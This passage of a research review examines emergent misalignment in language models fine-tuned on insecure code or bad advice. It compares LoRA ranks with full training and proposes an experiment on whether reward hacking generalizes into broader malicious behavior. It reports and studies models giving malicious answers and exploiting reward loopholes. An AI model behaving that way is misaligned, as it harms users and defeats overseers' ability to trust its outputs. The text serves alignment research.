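Distance from the training data offers a simpler explanation that doesn't involve a persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close test prompts were to the training data in the original model's activations. Closer prompts drew more malicious answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Training data written as code caused about half as much misalignment on average as the same content written as advice. This helps explain why training on insecure code causes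 less broad misalignment than training on bad advice, but not why insecure code causes more of it under LoRA than under full training.

The comparison may also be specific to one model. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Domingues and colleagues used a very similar rank-32 recipe on eight open models, most of them newer. After training on insecure code, the average misalignment rate on the same eight questions was 0.00, although the models showed more discrimination on a larger set of tests. Across 13 datasets, they found no clear relationship between model size and susceptibility.

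### Rank-1 adapters and earlier rank sweeps

Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a tiny update can cause emergent misalignment. They produced it in Qwen2.5-14B with one rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, about 19,000 trained parameters in a model of 14 billion. They used openly harmful data, which also causes broad misalignment under full training, so their result doesn't show that a small update is worse than a full one. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the rank-1 setup with risky financial advice and compared it to a rank-32 adapter. Both models became misaligned. Further training on good advice seemed to repair them within 40 examples, but that rapid recovery largely disappeared when the good answers were about as short as the bad ones.

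Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed the shortcut explanation a year before Drake and Eberstadt. Cundy predicted that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks, because the lowest ranks would learn too little and the highest could learn the narrow task precisely. Cundy trained the coding version of Qwen2.5-32B at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds per rank. Misalignment peaked at about 2% near rank 50, while the loss on new examples of insecure code fell steadily as rank increased.

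The peak fits the prediction, but it also fits the dose explanation, in which low ranks hadn't trained far enough. Most of the effect came from two test questions. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks, which Cundy says should not happen if limited capacity were the only cause.

In *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, Pepe and Tipirneni (2025) adapted one layer of the same model at a time. Emergent misalignment was generally stronger at rank 32 than at rank 4. It was strong when they adapted layer 21 or 41 but almost absent when they adapted layer 51, so the choice of layer can matter as much as the rank. Together, the sweeps don't support a rule that lower rank is always worse.

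### From bad examples to flawed rewards

All of these comparisons used supervised training on bad examples rather than optimizing a reward. Wang and colleagues report evidence that reward hacking also generalizes to other behavior, but it is unknown whether it generalizes more under a small update.

The effect may be weaker with rewards, because a reward carries much less information than a demonstration and capacity may never run short enough to favor a general change of character. But if the policy tries the exploit more often when it acts maliciously, rewarding the exploit would also strengthen the malicious character.

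An experiment could settle this by training the same model on a task with a known loophole, using several LoRA ranks and full fine-tuning. Control runs would use the same task with the loophole closed. Slower learning could be mistaken for safety, so researchers would save each policy when it reached set hacking rates, such as 25%, 50% and 75%, and then ask it unrelated questions. The questions should require prose answers, to avoid the problem with code replies.

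The runs should also include a KL penalty, since limiting distance from the starting model may work differently from limiting rank. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that such a penalty substantially reduced emergent misalignment in supervised training, though it hindered learning on an arithmetic task that required behavior very different from the starting model's.

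The misalignment rates in Drake and Eberstadt's five rank-32 runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point difference between two ranks with 80% probability would take about 20 runs per rank.

If low-rank policies gave more malicious answers than fully trained ones at the same hacking rate, the shortcut explanation would also apply to rewards, and restricting rank could make each remaining hack a sign of broader misbehavior. If both gave malicious answers equally often, the restriction would not add this risk, and the choice of rank would depend on how well it prevents hacking.
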